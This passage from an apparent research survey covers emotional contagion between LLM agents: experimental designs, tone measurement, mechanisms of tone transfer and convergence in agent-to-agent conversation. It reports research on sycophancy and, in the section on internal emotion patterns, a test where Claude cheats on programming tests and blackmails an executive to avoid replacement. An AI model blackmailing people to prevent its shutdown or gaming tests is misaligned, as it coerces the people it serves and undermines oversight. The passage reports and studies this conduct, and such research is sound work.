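| Random seeding | Gives an emotion to agents picked by chance | Prior similarity between the seeds and their neighbours | Whether the neighbours reacted to tone or to news |
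| Muting | Hides the agents' signals from one another | Topic, backend, prompt and setting, which all stay the same | Whether the hidden signals carried tone or news |
| Backend swap | Changes the model behind one agent | Habits that both agents share because they run on one model | Other differences between the two models |
| Replay | Restarts a conversation with one message in another tone | All five rival explanations | Whether the new wording also changed the facts |
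| Within-run comparison | Tracks whether an agent changes after its neighbours do | Anything constant during the run, such as the persona | Events that affect everyone at once |

Seeding experiments need a comparison group without a seed. In one of Durupinar's simulated evacuations, fairly nervous agents were panicked in 83% of their updates, although nobody had seeded any panic. If a researcher had seeded panic in that crowd without a comparison group, they could easily have attributed all the panic to the seed.

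Durupinar put the same 20 crowds through every condition of the muting experiment, so calmer personalities in the muted crowds can't explain why panic fell when agents could not perceive one another. The panic that remained shows how much arises without signals from neighbours.

A backend swap is most useful when it changes one side of an interaction at a time. Durupinar replaced the model behind the whole crowd, and panic stopped spreading. But the seeded agents also showed alarm in only 3% of their updates, down from 98%, so the experiment couldn't show whether the other agents would have responded to more of it. Ko and Geiping instead keep one agent's model, role and topic the same and change its partner, comparing how the agent ends a debate with a different model and with a copy of itself. They also convert each text into a list of numbers and subtract the average for its topic, so that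 differences between topics aren't mistaken for differences between models.

Replay is the strongest of these designs for testing tone, and it is impossible with people, who cannot unread a message. For example, researchers can send the release agent the alarmed warning in some runs and a flat one in others, starting from the same point each time. Everything else is identical, including the agent's "choice" to answer.

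It is hard to rewrite a message in a flat tone without changing its content. If the flat version omits "We could lose every customer record", it lowers the stakes as well as the emotional tone. People who haven't seen the replies should therefore check that both versions state the same facts. Using several flat rewrites would limit the effect of any one odd phrase, and a third version, reworded but still alarmed, would show how much rewording alone affects the replies.

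Durupinar's test of single agents comes close to a replay, since it varied one input at a time and drew 40 responses for each combination of inputs. With the stable persona, valence fell from 0.08 for a calm crowd to −0.20 for an alarmed one. However, the two descriptions described the crowd as behaving differently, rather than giving the same facts in a different tone.

An association that appears across runs can disappear when agents are compared only within each run. In Durupinar's evacuation, agents whose neighbours were all alarmed had valence 0.030 lower at the next update than agents with no alarmed neighbours. When Durupinar used only changes within each run and allowed for a general trend over time, the association vanished (0.002 in the opposite direction). Some runs may have been more alarming for everyone. In a calm plaza, where alarm was rare, the same adjustment only reduced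 the drop from 0.095 to 0.074. The evacuation runs lasted about a minute, which may have been too short to reveal a real effect, but they provide no evidence of step-by-step contagion by this test.

Researchers also need to know what results chance alone would produce. *Contagion Networks* (2026) measured how far one agent's preferences in judging answers carried over to another. All six estimates were positive, with averages from 0.14 to 0.30. The researchers then replaced the judgements with coin flips. The difference between the real and random results was not statistically significant (p = 0.18), but with only six pairs on each side, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

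### Measuring tone

Even a well-designed study can fail if it measures tone poorly. Ben Chaabane and colleagues tested four sentiment classifiers on 300 Moltbook records that they had checked by hand. In the results below, kappa measures agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| tabularisai multilingual BERT | 39% | 0.11 |
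| clapAI ModernBERT | 56% | 0.34 |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-XLM-RoBERTa | 62% | 0.43 |
| CardiffNLP Twitter-RoBERTa | 84% | 0.76 |

The weakest classifier was barely better than guessing at random among negative, neutral and positive, which would be right a third of the time. The researchers used the best classifier for their main analysis. Its score may slightly overstate its accuracy, because they chose it using the same 300 records.

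Rare tones are especially hard to measure. Suppose 80 of 1,000 posts are negative, and a classifier finds all 80 but also mislabels 5% of the other 920 as negative. Of the 126 posts it labels negative, 46 would be mistakes, which is more than a third.

Random mistakes in classifying tone mostly make a real link between messages and replies look weaker, but mistakes that depend on topic can create a link where there is none. For example, programmers talk about "killing" processes and "fatal" errors even when they are in a good mood. A classifier that treats these words as negative could label both a cheerful post about software and its cheerful reply as negative, and the match would look like contagion.

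Language models can use more context than a word list, so researchers increasingly use them as judges. *MoltNet* used GPT-5.1-nano to label sentiment, emotion and conflict. The researchers checked the model's reliability on token-trading posts, which a simple pattern search can identify. The two methods agreed almost perfectly, but spam is much easier to recognize than anger.

Model judges also have known biases. When they compare answers, they can favour those that are longer, appear in a particular position or were written by the same model. Their labels can also change with the wording of the instructions. A worse problem for research on contagion would be a judge whose rating of one text is affected by the tone of another. After reading a furious post, for example, a model may rate a neutral reply as angrier than it is. Researchers can prevent this by showing the judge each text separately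 and in random order, and can check a sample of its labels against people's. But without the surrounding conversation, the judge may miss the sarcasm in a reply such as "Great, another backup".

Another approach is to give the agent a questionnaire. Durupinar in effect uses one with two items, valence and arousal. The main model's answers were consistent, and rewording the instructions changed its valence scores by no more than 0.06. But consistent answers can still be wrong, and the scores also varied between models. The average difference in valence between the nervous and stable personas was 0.32 for the main model but only 0.08 for GPT-4o mini.

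Unusable answers can also bias the results. The smallest model that Durupinar tested failed to answer in the required format 67% of the time. With the stable persona, at least 68% of its answers to each scene were usable, compared with 18% to 30% with the nervous persona. An average of the usable answers would therefore mostly reflect the stable persona.

Questionnaires designed for people rely on the respondent having feelings to report. A model generates its answers from the same context as its messages. An answer may echo the most recent mood in that context, follow the assigned persona or repeat a denial of feelings learned in training. The question and answer can also affect what the agent writes next, so it is better to question a copy of the agent and keep the exchange out of the original conversation.

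Measuring a model's internal activity avoids these problems, but a story's topic can still be mistaken for its emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) tested whether grief stories about bereavement, ruined careers and broken relationships produced internal activity more similar to one another's than to that of rage stories on related topics. None of the 48 tests, which covered eight emotions in six models, was significant after correction for the number of tests. But each topic had only four stories, and most tests had only a 20% to 40% chance of detecting a difference of the size observed. The results therefore don't show whether the models represented grief itself or only the subjects that usually go with it.

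## How one agent's tone enters another agent's output

Suppose a replay experiment shows that the release agent sounds alarmed because of the warning's tone and not only its news. The tone could have affected the answer in at least five ways. The model may continue text in the style it has just read. It may take the alarm as evidence that the failure is serious. Its training may have made it go along with whoever writes to it. The warning may strengthen a pattern of activity associated with fear inside the network. Or a program may save the agent's alarm and put it into later prompts.

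These processes can work together. For example, a model could continue alarmed text in an alarmed style because of a fear pattern inside the network. But the processes lead to different predictions, and the evidence for some processes is much better than for others.

### Continuing the text

Learning to predict text can lead a model to match tone. In its training documents, one angry paragraph often follows another, so an angry continuation is a good prediction when the preceding text is angry.

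In *LLM Agents in Interaction*, Frisch and Giulianelli (2024) ran an early test with GPT-3.5 agents. Some had a "creative" persona, which was extroverted, agreeable, conscientious, neurotic and open to experience. The others had an "analytical" persona with the opposite traits. When each agent wrote a personal story alone, a simple program could identify the agent's persona from its word counts 98.5% of the time. When agents first read a story by an agent with the other persona, accuracy fell to 66%. The creative agents changed more. They used more words for sadness and other negative emotions, which had been typical of the analytical agents.

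The test covered only one exchange in one direction, and the agents may have borrowed each other's topics as well as their tone. *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner* (Kandra, Demberg and Koller, 2025) studied longer conversations between two agents prompted to use different styles, and found that their sentence structures grew more similar as they talked. This is useful evidence for continuation because sentence structure conveys little information about the world.

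If matching comes from text prediction, it should also occur in models not trained as assistants. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen open models replace one speaker's lines in existing human dialogues. They measured how closely each new line matched the line before it, then compared the results with those for the original human lines. In 79% of these comparisons, the models reused significantly more of the previous line's words than people had. Models that had only learned to predict text generally matched the previous line's style more closely than models further trained as assistants.

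The tendency also appears in ordinary use. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, analysed real conversations with ChatGPT and scored how much each side matched the other:

score = P(reply has a feature, given that the message has it) − P(reply has the feature)

For function words, such as pronouns and articles, ChatGPT's average score was 0.068 and its users' was 0.035. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. But subtracting the overall rate does not remove the effect of topic. In the earlier example of data breaches and houseplants, the same formula gives negative tone a score of 0.11, even though no agent influenced another. Topic especially affects the noun scores, since anyone who answers a question about baking will probably mention the oven.

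Two agents may also match because they would have written the same thing anyway. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5 agents play a game in which one described an abstract shape and the other had to pick it out. They then built artificial pairs by combining rounds about the same shape, at a similar stage, from two separate games. The agents' words overlapped as much in the artificial pairs as in the real ones. Human partners, by contrast, shared more wording with each other than with strangers, and this difference grew during the game.

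The GPT-5 agents' overlap was already close to its maximum, which left little room for a partner to increase it. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that models can form conventions with each other, though not with people, which is another reason not to generalize from this game. Artificial pairs would still be a good test for tone, also. If an agent's replies match the tone of the message they answer no better than that of a comparable message from another conversation, the agent is not continuing its partner's tone. Most of the studies so far measured vocabulary or grammar rather than mood, so they show only that it is plausible for agents to copy each other's moods.

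### Treating emotion as news

An agent may instead sound alarmed because it has concluded from another agent's alarm that something is wrong. The agents in Durupinar's simulated crowd interpreted their neighbours' behaviour partly according to their own personalities, but that behaviour conveyed both the neighbours' mood and information about what was happening.

Sofroniew and colleagues found clearer evidence that a model can respond to what a message means rather than how it sounds. In one test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cheerful user said they had taken the painkiller Tylenol and asked for help getting more. The researchers changed only the dose, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a life-threatening 8,000. At the higher dose, the pattern for "terrified" was stronger just before the model's answer, even though the user sounded just as happy.

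Because the danger in that test came from the dose rather than anyone's emotion, the test shows that the model assesses situations, but not that it treats another party's fear as evidence about them. The test suggested earlier, in which the database agent sends the same warning every morning, would help settle whether it does.

Interpretation doesn't always make tones match, either. An emergency operator who takes a caller's panic seriously will usually answer calmly. Sofroniew and colleagues saw something similar when a user wrote to Claude in frenzied excitement. The "calm" pattern was almost absent while the model processed the message but active during its measured reply. An agent could therefore take an alarmed warning seriously and stop the release while still sounding composed.

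### Training for agreeableness

After a model learns to predict text, developers train it further to be a helpful assistant. This post-training could make agents warmer and less hostile regardless of what they read. It could also encourage sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering someone at the expense of accuracy. Two sycophantic agents would tend to match each other's enthusiasm.

Sofroniew and colleagues found that strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while weakening them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one example, a user claimed to have painted a flood six months before it happened. Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a way to test the claim. With the "loving" pattern strengthened, it called the paintings "a profound gift" and advised the user to paint sunrises.

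In that experiment, though, the researchers supplied the warmth themselves. When they compared Claude before and after post-training, the training had strengthened patterns such as "reflective" and "gloomy" and weakened both "exuberant" and "spiteful". When a user told each version that it was "basically perfect", the earlier version replied that it was flattered, and the later one that such praise made it "a bit uncomfortable". Post-training seems to have made this model less likely to match either enthusiasm or hostility.

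*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models had similar tendencies to express distress before post-training, but that post-training increased the tendency in Gemma. The effect of post-training therefore depends on how a developer trains the model, and it does not always make agents more agreeable.

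An agreeable persona may also make an agent more likely to match its partner. In Frisch and Giulianelli's experiment, the agreeable agents adapted more than the antagonistic ones. But the two personas differed in four other traits, and the researchers suspected that openness to experience was responsible.

Sycophancy could build up over many turns, with each compliment prompting a bigger one. The tests on Claude don't show whether this happens, because they used opening claims and feedback on earlier answers rather than long conversations. In Blevins's ChatGPT data, which included conversations of up to ten exchanges, function-word matching did not consistently rise or fall. But even a constant tendency to match can gradually bring two agents closer, and matching someone's pronouns is very different from flattering them. Long conversations can also move a model away from its trained character,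 along what researchers call the Assistant Axis.

A direct test would send the same warm or hostile messages to a model before and after post-training. If both versions respond in the same tone, post-training is not the cause.

### Emotion patterns inside the model

To derive their emotion patterns, Sofroniew and colleagues used 1,200 of Claude's stories for each emotion. They recorded the network's activity from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they then calculated:

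pattern = average activity on that emotion's stories − average activity across all emotions

They also removed components prominent in emotionally neutral text. They strengthened an emotion by adding its pattern to the network's activity while the model worked, and weakened it by subtracting the pattern.

The effects extended beyond cheating on programming tests to blackmail. In another test, Claude worked as a company's email assistant and learned that a new system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. When the researchers slightly strengthened "desperate", the rate rose to 72%, and when they slightly strengthened "calm", it fell to zero. A little more anger also increased blackmail, but a very angry model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with nothing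 to threaten the executive with.

Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues in which the human's and the assistant's emotions were chosen independently. They found one set of patterns that represents the current speaker's emotion and an almost unrelated set that represents the other party's. Both sets worked the same way for the human, the assistant and characters called "Person 1" and "Person 2". Claude therefore has no special pattern for its own anger, and the pattern that is active during another agent's furious message can also be active during Claude's reply.

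A user's fury does not automatically carry over into the model's reply. The researchers wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one that would suit an answer. The strengths of the patterns at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with their strengths just before the reply (0.11, where 1 would be a perfect match). In other cases, an emotion did persist. In two versions of one message, a user said their marriage had been going either well or badly, then described the same plans for an anniversary party. The "happy" pattern just before the answer was weaker in the version where the marriage had been going badly.

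Independent researchers have reproduced part of this work in other models. Hollowell repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without post-training. The main dimension along which the patterns varied had a correlation of 0.72 with people's ratings of valence, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The correlation for arousal was 0.67, but it depended on using all 171 emotions and the later layers of the network, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. Its results for arousal depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

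Neither team strengthened or weakened the patterns, so neither tested whether the patterns affect behaviour. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) describes another team's work on Llama and Qwen models, in which changing arousal affected sycophancy and how often the models refused requests. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues removed emotion patterns from two small Qwen models. The models' accuracy at judging the sentiment of tweets fell by 2.4 and 1.1 percentage points more than after random changes of a similar size. For film reviews, the additional loss was smaller and not statistically significant.

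Detecting an emotion pattern is weaker evidence that a model has a concept of that emotion than changing the pattern and observing the effect. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that a story's emotion can also be identified from much simpler descriptions of words, which represent each word by the same set of numbers in every context. A story about a jobless man who faces arrest after his wife has left him can be full of words that usually occur near "desperate" without containing that word. This is a good reason to doubt that detection alone demonstrates a concept of desperation, but it does not explain why changing a dose activated "terrified" or why strengthening "desperate" led to blackmail.

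In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied how an emotion can keep affecting a model after researchers stop strengthening it. They had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and added a positive or negative pattern whenever the model dealt with one of them. They then turned the pattern off and asked the model to choose a place. The more positive the pattern had been, the more often the model chose the place paired with it.

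One reason was that the pattern had changed the model's descriptions. When Berg and Kaiser had the model process the same descriptions again without the pattern, the words alone still affected its choice. The pattern also affected the choice without changing the words. A model saves intermediate calculations about earlier text in a cache so that it does not have to repeat them. In a second experiment, Berg and Kaiser kept every word the same and applied the pattern only while the model built this cache, and the choice still shifted clearly in five of the seven models. This effect was nearly absent in a model without post-training. It was about as large when the descriptions concerned someone else's visit, so the model seems to have attached the valence to the place rather than to itself.

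Agents that exchange only text do not share a cache. The hidden effect could therefore prolong an emotion within one agent, but the emotion could spread to another agent only through the text.

It is unclear whether these patterns carry tone from one agent to the next. Researchers could test this by giving an agent an alarmed message and weakening the agent's fear pattern while it writes a reply. If the reply is just as alarmed as one written without this change, the fear pattern does not carry the alarm.

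### Stored moods

Sofroniew and colleagues found no lasting mood in Claude's network activity, so a mood that outlasts a conversation probably needs to be stored somewhere else. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sentipolis*, built a simulated town of 25 agents with such a store. Each agent has three numbers between −1 and 1 for pleasure, arousal and dominance (how far it feels in control). Fast updates follow the turns of a conversation. Slow updates occur when the agent reflects on its experiences and memories. Between updates, the numbers decay towards zero:

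new state = old state × 2^(−elapsed time / 120 minutes)

If an agent's pleasure score is −0.8 after a quarrel and nothing else happens, the score would be −0.4 two hours later and −0.2 two hours after that. The program compares the agent's scores with people's emotion ratings to find a suitable label, and a language model expands the label into a short description for the agent's prompt. The program also saves an emotion with each memory, so remembering the quarrel can bring some of the mood back.

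Fu and colleagues compared this system with *Generative Agents*, an earlier simulation in which agents remember events but have no stored mood. Three language models judged the agents' behaviour over 12 simulated hours. The table shows the lowest and highest changes in score across the three judges.

| Backend model | Emotional continuity | Communication | Empathy | Believability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
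| GPT-5.2 | +110% to +316% | +22% to +70% | +22% to +34% | +35% to +85% |
| Grok 4 | −6% to +30% | +12% to +48% | −8% to −4% | +25% to +61% |
| GPT-4o mini | +68% to +189% | +4% to +25% | +18% to +26% | −26% to −7% |

The clearest drawback is the decline in believability for GPT-4o mini. Fu and colleagues suspect that smaller models treat the description of a mood as an instruction to exaggerate it. Agents with stored moods also broke social norms slightly more often. The researchers consider this realistic, but it could be a problem for a company that uses agents to answer customers.

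To find out which parts of the system mattered, the researchers removed them one at a time from agents running on the Kimi K2 model. Emotional continuity fell by 1.7 points out of 10 without the link between mood, memory and writing, and by 1.9 when the prompt contained the raw numbers instead of a description. Without decay, believability fell by 1.2. These figures follow the paper's text, because the caption of its results table reverses the comparison. They suggest that the benefit did not come merely from a longer prompt, but they come from only one backend and one judge.

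Fu and colleagues argue that agents without a stored mood suffer from "emotional amnesia". After an argument, an agent may greet its opponent the next time they meet as if nothing had happened. Their results support this for GPT-5.2, whose continuity score without a stored mood works out at only 1.6 to 3.2 out of 10. But Grok 4 scored between 4.4 and 6.0 without a stored mood, and adding one made much less difference, so some models can apparently recover much of the mood from their memories of events. An agent can also reread an argument that is still in its context, so amnesia should be worst when the program has deleted the conversation or kept only a dry summary.

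*Sentipolis* tests whether an agent keeps its own mood, not whether it passes the mood on. Still, storing moods could help them spread, because an agent upset by one conversation would bring its mood to its next partner. If researchers erase the stored mood and the emotional labels on the agent's memories, and it is just as upset in its next conversation, the stored mood and labels are not what kept it upset.

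### Telling the mechanisms apart

Researchers could help distinguish the mechanisms by clearing the conversation from an agent's context while keeping its saved notes and mood, swapping its backend model, or paraphrasing the message it answers to remove the emotional words. The table shows what should happen if each mechanism acts alone.

| Mechanism | Transcript cleared | Backend swapped | Emotional words paraphrased away |
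|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | Matching stops immediately | Matching continues, and is usually closer in a model without post-training | Matching mostly stops |
| Interpretation | Alarm stops unless the agent has noted the danger | Alarm continues if the new model draws the same conclusion | Alarm weakens, but worrying facts still cause some |
| Agreeable training | General warmth remains, but agreement with this partner stops | Warmth and agreement change with the new model's training | Warmth remains, and the agent still agrees with its partner's stance |
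| Internal emotion patterns | Patterns weaken once the model processes only the remaining text | The old model's hidden traces disappear, and the new model forms its own patterns from the text | Patterns weaken unless the situation itself suggests the emotion |
| Stored mood | Mood remains until it decays | Mood remains, but the new model may express it differently | An earlier mood remains, but the new message changes it less |

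## Two models in conversation: convergence, drift and stable end states

When the release agent answers the database agent's warning, the database agent replies. After 20 such exchanges, the two agents have written most of what either of them reads. They may have settled on a tone between their original ones, or one may have adopted the other's. They may also have ended up with a tone that neither had at the start, which simple matching can't explain. To tell these outcomes apart, a researcher needs to know what tone each agent would have reached with a different partner.

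### Opposed moods over 20 rounds

In *Don't Get Too Excited*, Fazzi, Hinge and colleagues (2025) gave pairs of agents opposite moods and let them chat. Each agent played a person, such as Marie, a 37-year-old Frenchwoman, and its prompt stated how pleasant and how intense that person's current emotion was. The researchers first tested how well 12 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) could write in a prompted mood, then continued with the best four. They ran 10 conversations of 20 rounds for each model and each pairing of moods.

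A separate program scored the valence and arousal of every message. The table shows the average gap between the two agents in the first and last rounds, on a five-point scale. The happy and angry agents both started excited, while the calm agent started with a neutral valence.

| Model | Happy and angry: valence gap | Angry and calm: valence gap | Angry and calm: arousal gap | Happy and calm: arousal gap |
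|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 2.0 → 0.2 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 1.8 → 0.1 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 | 1.0 → 0.0 | 1.9 → 0.2 | 2.2 → 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 2.2 → 0.2 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 1.5 → 0.3 |
| Mistral | 1.9 → 1.4 | 1.1 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 0.1 | 2.0 → 0.3 |

Happy and angry agents ended up with almost the same valence in three of the four models. Gemma 2's agents converged by round 8, and Llama 3's only near the end. Mistral's agents stayed 1.4 points apart in valence, but their arousal converged when one of them was calm.

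In one Llama 3.2 conversation, the angry agent played an American called Alex and opened with "Another disaster waiting to happen!" The other agent, Marie, laughed and told Alex to enjoy the ride. Two messages later, Alex proposed throwing caution to the wind.

A calm partner often improved an angry agent's mood. With Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral, the angry agent's valence rose and its arousal fell slightly. The gap in arousal between the two agents almost disappeared, so the calm agent's arousal must have risen considerably.

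Llama 3.2's results raise a bigger doubt. When its angry agent talked to its calm one, both became more positive, ending near the positive part of the scale. One had started out negative and the other neutral, so neither agent's shift to a positive tone can have come from its partner's prompt. The models also tended to write more positively than a negative prompt called for, often by more than two points. The angry agent may therefore have become more positive because its model usually writes that way. A pair of equally angry agents would show how fast anger fades without a calmer partner, but the opposed pairings don't provide that comparison.

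Some agents also ran out of things to say. Two agents playing Ana, an excited Spanish teenager, and Jacob, a calm British man, said goodbye well before the 20 rounds were over, then kept exchanging farewells and emojis until the end. Two agents that write only "Ciao!" will have nearly the same tone whatever their moods were.

### Who pulls whom

Ko and Geiping supplied the missing baseline. They had two models argue for and against a proposal such as free college tuition, using copies of the same model in self-play and different models in mixed play.

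The researchers compared the final messages, each in the form of 384 numbers. Suppose for simplicity that one number is enough. Model A's self-play debates end at 0 and model B's at 10. When the two models debate each other, A ends at 3 and B at 9. The main measures are then:

- Partnerward pull, the share of the distance to the partner's self-play endpoint that a model covers. A moves 3 of the 10 units towards B, so its pull is 0.3. B moves 1 unit towards A, so its pull is 0.1.
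- Dominance, the partner's pull minus the model's own. B's dominance over A is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.
- Contraction, the share of the original gap that disappears. The gap shrinks from 10 to 6, so contraction is 40%.

With 384 numbers, the formulas are:

pull of A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Here s is a model's endpoint in self-play and m is its endpoint in mixed play. The dot product in the first formula gives the part of A's movement in B's direction.

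In one dimension, the two pulls add up to the contraction, but in more dimensions, models can also move sideways. If A and B in the example each moved 4 units sideways in opposite directions, their pulls would still be 0.3 and 0.1, but they would end 10 units apart, so the contraction would be zero.

Across 17 pairings, contraction averaged 23.6%. It was highest between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, at 68.0%, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash did not get closer (−1.3%). Pull ranged from 0.266 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.665 for GPT-4.1 nano, though GPT-4.1 nano had only one partner. The other models were between 0.357 and 0.588. Pulls of this size would close most of the gap between two typical models if they moved only along the line between them, so much of the movement must have been sideways. Ko and Geiping found that most of this sideways movement was no larger than a model's ordinary variation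 from topic to topic.

Claude Haiku dominated all five of its partners, but its lead over Qwen 3.5 was within the margin of error. Its dominance was greatest over Nemotron (0.538), yet the pair's contraction was only 4.0%. Nemotron moved in Claude Haiku's direction without ending up much closer to it.

Chance can inflate the pull. Suppose A usually ends at (0, 0) and B at (10, 0), but A's one self-play debate on a topic happens to end at (0, 5). If A then ends at (0, 0) in mixed play, the formula gives a pull of 0.2, even though B had no influence. Chance biases contraction less, because it is about as likely to widen the gap in mixed play as in self-play. This bias might account for part of GPT-4.1 nano's high pull, since its self-play endpoints varied more between topics than those of the other six models. It explains Claude Haiku's low pull less well, because that model's endpoints also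 varied a good deal.

Ko and Geiping use the term "attractor" for the region where a model's self-play debates end. In mathematics, an attractor is a set of states that a system settles into. These regions are broad. In five of eight models, the final messages differed more between topics than the first messages did.

The evidence that each model has a region of its own is also weaker than it looks. The main score takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. All eight models score above 1, but a score below 1 is impossible because the distance between two sets of points always includes the spread within each set. In a separate, more informative test, endpoints grouped by model rather than by topic, but only weakly (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1).

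### Praise, cheerfulness and opinion

To find out what the models were passing on, Ko and Geiping had another language model rate each message for traits such as flattery. They defined trait transfer as a model's average rating with a given partner minus its average in self-play. If a model scores 0.3 for flattery in self-play and 0.4 with a flattering partner, the transfer is 0.1. The table shows each model's own ratings and its average effect on its partners.

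| Model | Own positivity | Effect on partners' positivity | Own flattery | Effect on partners' flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.63 | +0.13 | 0.52 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.49 | +0.05 | 0.52 | +0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.37 | +0.05 | 0.48 | +0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.21 | −0.18 | 0.28 | −0.04 |
| Nemotron | 0.18 | −0.19 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.17 | −0.21 | 0.25 | −0.04 |

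The three most positive models made their partners more positive, and the three least positive made theirs less positive. A little of this is arithmetic, because a cheerful model's partners are the less cheerful models, which have more room to rise. But if every model wrote equally positively in mixed play, regardless of its partner, the effects would differ by only about 0.09, whereas the actual range is 0.34. This is some of the best evidence that emotional tone passes between models, although Grok's partners may also write less cheerfully because it keeps disagreeing with them.

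Flattery followed the same pattern. In a debate about school uniforms, Gemini praised GPT-4o mini's thoughtful points, and GPT-4o mini thanked Gemini for its openness. Before long, the two models were mostly calling each other inspiring.

Claude Haiku instead spread commentary on the conversation itself. Such remarks made up about a third of its argumentative moves, and their share of its partners' moves rose by 15 percentage points on average. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Claude Haiku asked Gemini whether the two of them had "actually stress-tested this consensus". Gemini called this "a critical metacognitive insight" and began to analyse the conversation too.

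Opinions followed tone only loosely. After each turn, the agents rated their agreement with statements about the topic from 1 to 5. In mixed play, the Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutral, whichever side they had started on. GPT agents that were supposed to oppose a proposal sometimes came to support it. Grok remained strongly supportive throughout, even as its messages grew more similar in style to its opponents', so measuring style alone would have wrongly suggested that they agreed.

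### How small biases add up

In most of these debates, the agents also became friendlier. Between the first and last three turns, the average positivity rating rose from 0.16 to 0.48, agreement rose from 0.28 to 0.69, and negativity fell from 0.31 to 0.13. A small bias in each reply could produce such a change.

Suppose that a program rates warmth from 0 to 10, and that each reply keeps 90% of the warmth of the message before it and adds a little of its own:

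new warmth = 0.9 × previous warmth + 0.8

A conversation that starts at 2 reaches 2.6 after one reply, 5.9 after ten and 7.7 after thirty. One that starts at 10 cools slowly. Both approach 8, where the 0.8 that each reply adds exactly replaces the 10% that it loses. This makes 8 an attractor, and no single reply has to be remarkably warm for the conversation to reach it. If each reply kept only half of the previous warmth and added 4, the attractor would still be 8, but it would be stronger because the conversation would get there in a few replies.

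Researchers can look for such end points in a "telephone game", in which each agent rewrites a text and passes it to the next. Unlike agents in a conversation, each agent sees only the latest version, so a tone survives only if it is still in the text. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) tracked positivity, toxicity, difficulty and length along such chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They found biases and attractors that depended on the original text, the instructions, the model and its size. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length. A chain can settle at a low level of toxicity as well as a high one, so this does not mean that texts became more toxic.

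Chains show that a tendency too small to notice in one answer can matter after many. They can't show how two agents affect each other, because no agent gets a reply. An experimenter could test whether a conversation follows the equation by inserting an emotionally flat message halfway through. If small biases are responsible, warmth should drop and then climb again towards the same level.

### The "spiritual bliss" pattern

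The best-known end state is the "spiritual bliss" attractor state, which appeared in conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic named and described it in the model's system card (a report released with a new model) in May 2025. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, the copies explored philosophy, then thanked each other profusely, and finally exchanged symbols, using very little vocabulary. Jake Eaton opened *Claude Finds God*, his interview with Bowman and Fish, with a line from one of these conversations: "All gratitude in one spiral, all recognition in one turn".

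Ko and Geiping put the pattern's frequency at more than 90% of self-play conversations, while a forum post, *'Spiritual bliss' attractor state*, puts it at about 100% of open-ended ones.

Other companies' models do the same. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) paired each of seven models with a copy of itself for five dialogues of 60 messages, each starting with "Hello!" The prompt told both copies that they were AI agents with complete freedom to explore any topic. A language model sorted each dialogue into one of six phases, and the last two count as bliss.

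Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all reached bliss before the halfway point and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. One pair of Grok agents instead became absorbed in an apparently invented lawsuit about a flood and began message after message with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". A pair of GPT-4.1 nano agents wrote a myth about a "First Weaver" and ended by explaining how to turn it into a PDF.

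One explanation of the bliss pattern is compounding, an idea Ko and Geiping credit to the writer Scott Alexander. Each copy returns its partner's warmth in a slightly stronger form, and over dozens of turns gratitude grows into bliss. This fits the gradual progress through the phases and the friendlier ending of ordinary debates. But it doesn't explain why the agents become mystical rather than very enthusiastic about some other subject.

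The subject of the conversation may explain part of that, but it can't explain all of it. Two AI agents with no task tend to discuss their own nature, and much human writing about consciousness is spiritual. When Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the same prompt but opened three DeepSeek dialogues with an arithmetic problem, none of them reached bliss. But in one of Ko and Geiping's debates on an assigned topic, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 still finished with lines such as "Stillness shared" and "Here."

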